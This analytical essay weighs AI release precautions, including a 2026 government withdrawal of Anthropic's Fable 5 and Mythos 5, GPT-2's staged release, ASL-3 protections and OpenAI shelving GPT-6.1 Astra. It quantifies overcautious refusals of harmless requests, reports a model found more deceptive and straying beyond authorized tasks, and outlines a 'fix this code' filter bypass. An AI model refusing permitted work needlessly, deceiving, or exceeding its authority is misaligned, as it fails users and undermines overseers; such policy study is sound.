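Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, has filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations that defend computer networks could use it. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

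The department's letter cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the concern. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to all foreigners and did not explain which of those uses the models made possible.

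According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials also told reporters that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable's filters that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes.

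Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who once worked at Microsoft, to review Amazon's findings. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Moussouris found Fable refused to review a piece of faulty code for security problems but wrote patches when the researchers told it to "fix this code". The researchers then manually turned its answers into scripts for testing the patches. An attacker could find flaws in the same way, but people who defend networks need to make this request every day.

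Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic asked eight other models to produce the same demonstration, and all of them could, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it had itself chosen Moussouris. But about 100 security professionals soon signed an open letter making the same point about other models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

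If the check is right, the withdrawal prevented very little harm. Suppose there was a 2 percent chance that someone would use the trick in an attack costing $10 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. If nine in ten such attackers could have done the same with another model, withdrawing Fable reduced the expected loss by only $20 million. In the threshold formula, *H* is smaller when other available models pose the same danger.

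The government also had a better argument, based on option value, that didn't depend on Amazon's trick. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports an official's remark that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability, so the government had reason to prepare. However, the order also took Mythos 5 away from organizations that were using it to find and repair flaws, which could only slow the preparations.

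Users lost the models for 19 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most people lost only Fable's advantage over the next best alternative. Security experts had stronger complaints. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, says the order set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. Other experts feared that AI companies would remove useful abilities to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic later listed the episode in the prospectus for its stock market launch and warned that similar actions could seriously damage its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total loss.

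The government lifted the order in two stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. According to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Lutnick explained that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

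In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to report serious misuse quickly. The filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some of the order's harm continued after it ended. Moussouris had predicted something similar when she wrote that any fix would make the model worse for defenders.

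Judging by what both sides have made public, Amazon's trick probably gave attackers nothing new, so the order was probably a false positive as a measure against that danger. But there is a real danger that people will misuse a model as good at hacking as Mythos, and as a measure against that, the order was not a false positive, even if it was badly aimed.

On the published evidence, the order was not justified, because the government could have set Anthropic a deadline for a better filter and left the models on sale, at least to the organizations it later approved. An official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", but a few hours is little time to exhaust the alternatives. However, the government may have had evidence it couldn't publish. Conner, who is very critical of the secrecy, allows that the action may have been legitimate.

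### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

People who think AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products often cite GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in fluent English. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published only a version less than a tenth the size, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam in bulk.

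When OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, it had some convincing samples of the model's writing but no evidence that anyone had misused it. The company said it was not sure the decision was right and acknowledged that other researchers could build a copy. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work hard to reproduce.

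OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5. By then two graduates of Brown University had published their own copy, made with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes what the company and its partners had learned. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of the full model's news articles 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the May version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI found people discussing misuse on public forums, but it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The report warned that well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, would be harder to spot.

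OpenAI's fear had some basis. In October 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used GPT-2 to submit 1,001 fake public comments about an Idaho health proposal to a government website. They made up more than half of all the comments received, and he then withdrew them. Within a few years, people were using better models for most of the things OpenAI had worried about. But the full GPT-2 has been free to download since 2019, and it never caused the flood of fake text the company had described.

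OpenAI probably did not need to hold GPT-2 back. The decision was still reasonable because OpenAI could publish the model later but could not recall it once people had copies, and researchers waited less than nine months. The delay could not have prevented much in any case, since a determined group could build its own copy for the price of a car.

### "Cannot rule out" as a company standard

Anthropic's safety policy sorts protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, adds defenses against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and against theft of the model. The policy requires the higher level when a model reaches a certain capability threshold and, as Anthropic explains, also when the company has "not yet determined" that the model is far enough below it. For weapons, the threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with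 a basic technical education make one.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that earlier models were over the threshold for these protections but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model was over it. One piece of evidence was a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, at the same time with the ordinary protections.

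Suppose the tests leave a 30 percent chance that a model is over the threshold. The company could release it with ordinary protections if the rule required danger to be more likely than not, but a "cannot rule out" rule requires stronger protections, because 30 percent is far too high to dismiss. Whoever wants the lighter protections has to supply the evidence, and the stronger ones apply if it is inconclusive, so the policy has the form of a full reversal of the burden of proof.

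Doubt has much milder consequences here than in drug law, however, because the model still goes on sale. The rule is therefore easy to defend, because protections are worthwhile even against an unlikely danger if they do much less harm than missing that danger would.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives a further reason for acting early. The company expected its next models to come closer to the threshold, so releasing Opus 4 with the protections was useful practice even if the model was harmless. Anthropic had begun preparing the protections before any model needed them.

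Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, had recommended a similar approach for the higher safety levels, in which developers would leave a larger margin for error and carry the burden of proof until better tests existed. She also pointed out that developers need to be accountable for classifying a dangerous model too low. The "cannot rule out" standard doesn't solve this problem, because Anthropic still decides for itself when it has ruled something out.

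Later research has not settled whether Opus 4 needed the protections. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 beginners a series of laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 percent of those with AI models completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. However, the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI reducing a beginner's chances or more than doubling them.

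When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it called such evidence ambiguous and added that by the time a long laboratory study is finished, the company has stronger models than those studied. This is a weakness of the "cannot rule out" standard when models improve quickly, because quick tests stop being informative once every new model passes them and long studies finish too late. Every later model then gets the stronger protections, whether or not it is dangerous.

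### What it costs to refuse harmless requests

The main ASL-3 defense against misuse is a set of filters, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an earlier research version. That version increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 per million requests, nearly all of them presumably harmless. It also increased the computing required by 23.7 percent. Anthropic has since reported a version that refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary requests and adds about 1 percent to the computing required.

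These averages don't show how unevenly the mistakes affect different users. The research filters wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a test at school and college level, but 26 percent in a test at graduate level. A chemist may run into such a filter several times a day, even if people with everyday requests never notice it. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink, but only if the company spends more on computing.

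*BioFirewall* (2026) gives more recent figures, for a task in which Claude models had to check biological sequences for danger. It did not test the ASL-3 filters separately, only how often each model refused to look at a sequence at all:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

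Sonnet 5 refused 6 more of every 100 toxins than Opus 4.8 did, and 31 more of every 100 harmless sequences. Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how common toxins are. If a laboratory checked 100,000 sequences and 100 were toxins, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 6 more toxins and 31,000 more harmless sequences. Missing a toxin would have to be about 5,000 times as bad as a needless refusal to justify that. Even with Opus 4.8, almost 99 percent of the refusals would be unnecessary.

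A needless refusal usually does little harm, so a high share of them can be acceptable. Anthropic says that it deliberately sets its hacking filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When Fable blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than none. That lowers *C* and so justifies a more sensitive filter. The harm is greater for a programmer whose job is finding security flaws, because they get weaker answers all day.

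### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* quoted Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, as saying the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

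This is a stronger kind of evidence than OpenAI had in 2019 or Anthropic had in 2025. Those companies worried about what people might do with a model, whereas here the testers had watched the model misbehave. The tests could still have been a poor guide to ordinary use, but after the Mythos 5 incident in July, there was good evidence that a model straying beyond its instructions was a danger.

Users seem to have lost little by going without the model in October, since OpenAI released a newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company had more to lose because competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A company that gives up sales because of its own test results probably believes them, although it also benefits from a reputation for caution.

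On the reported evidence, the decision was justified. Whether it was necessary is unknown, because the public never used the model.

### Judging a precaution that may have worked

| Precaution | Who decided | Justified at the time? | Unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying the full GPT-2 | OpenAI | Yes, as a cheap delay | Probably |
| Extra protections for Opus 4 | Anthropic | Yes | Unsettled |
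| Withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | Not on the published evidence | Unsettled |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Yes, as reported | Unsettled |

GPT-2 is the easiest case to judge because OpenAI eventually removed the precaution and people could see what happened without it. Opus 4 never went on sale without its filters, and Fable 5 came back with stricter ones.

Nobody is known to have made a biological weapon with the help of Opus 4, but this is almost no evidence that the protections were needless, as a critic could claim, or that they worked, as Anthropic could claim. Suppose that in May 2025 there was an even chance that the model could give an amateur serious help. Suppose also that if it could, the chance of an attack within a year was 10 percent without the protections and 0.5 percent with them. A year without an attack then lowers the chance that the model could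 give such help from 50 percent to 49.9 percent. Without the protections, it would have lowered that chance only to 47.4 percent, so the protections weakened evidence that was already weak.

Judging whether a precaution was needed requires better evidence than the absence of disasters. Banning a wood preservative removes the evidence, but a developer can store an AI model indefinitely and test the same model years later, with its filters on or off. An 18-month laboratory study is too slow to inform a decision about releasing a model next week, but it can still help determine whether an old decision was right.

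This works only if someone keeps the right records:

| What to keep | What it could show later |
|---|---|
| A dated statement of the feared harm, how likely it seemed and why | Whether the evidence supported the measure when officials or the company took it |
| The model, with each version of its safeguards | Whether it really had the dangerous ability |
| A random sample of blocked requests, judged by outside experts | What share of the refusals was unnecessary |
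| A random sample of allowed requests | How often the safeguards missed something |
| A record of who lost access and what they used instead | What the measure cost, and whether it pushed people toward something worse |

The samples of requests would be the most awkward to keep. Anthropic already stores Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks on its filters, and says this has put it at some disadvantage with customers. A small sample with the names removed would be less intrusive, but it would be harder to tell whether a request came from a toxicologist or a poisoner. Some tests of a stored model would be dangerous to run, so only a few secure laboratories could do them.

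The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes rules that would create part of this record for official orders. The government would publish its criteria for restricting a model. It would have to write down its findings before issuing an emergency order and send them to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

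The written finding is the most valuable part of the proposal, because without one nobody can later tell an unlucky decision from a careless one. But the proposal would require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", so the government could act only after the damage had begun. That is too strict for a model that could help cripple a power grid. The test in the European antibiotics case, that the risk must be more than conjecture, would suit emergencies better. The 30-day limit is sensible, though it would not have affected an order that lasted 19 days.

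Officials would also need a way to describe how serious a weakness is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a method of getting around a model's safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It might score fairly high on the others, since it took three words, though the researchers had to do some of the work by hand. Companies shouldn't have the last word on how their own products are judged, but with even a flawed scale, both sides in June would have had to say what they disagreed about.

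The government could still release Amazon's report, its own test results and its reasons for ordering a complete withdrawal instead of setting a deadline. Outside researchers could then run the same prompts on the June version of Fable and on the models that had stayed on sale, to find out whether the order had prevented a new danger or had only removed one of many sources of an existing danger.
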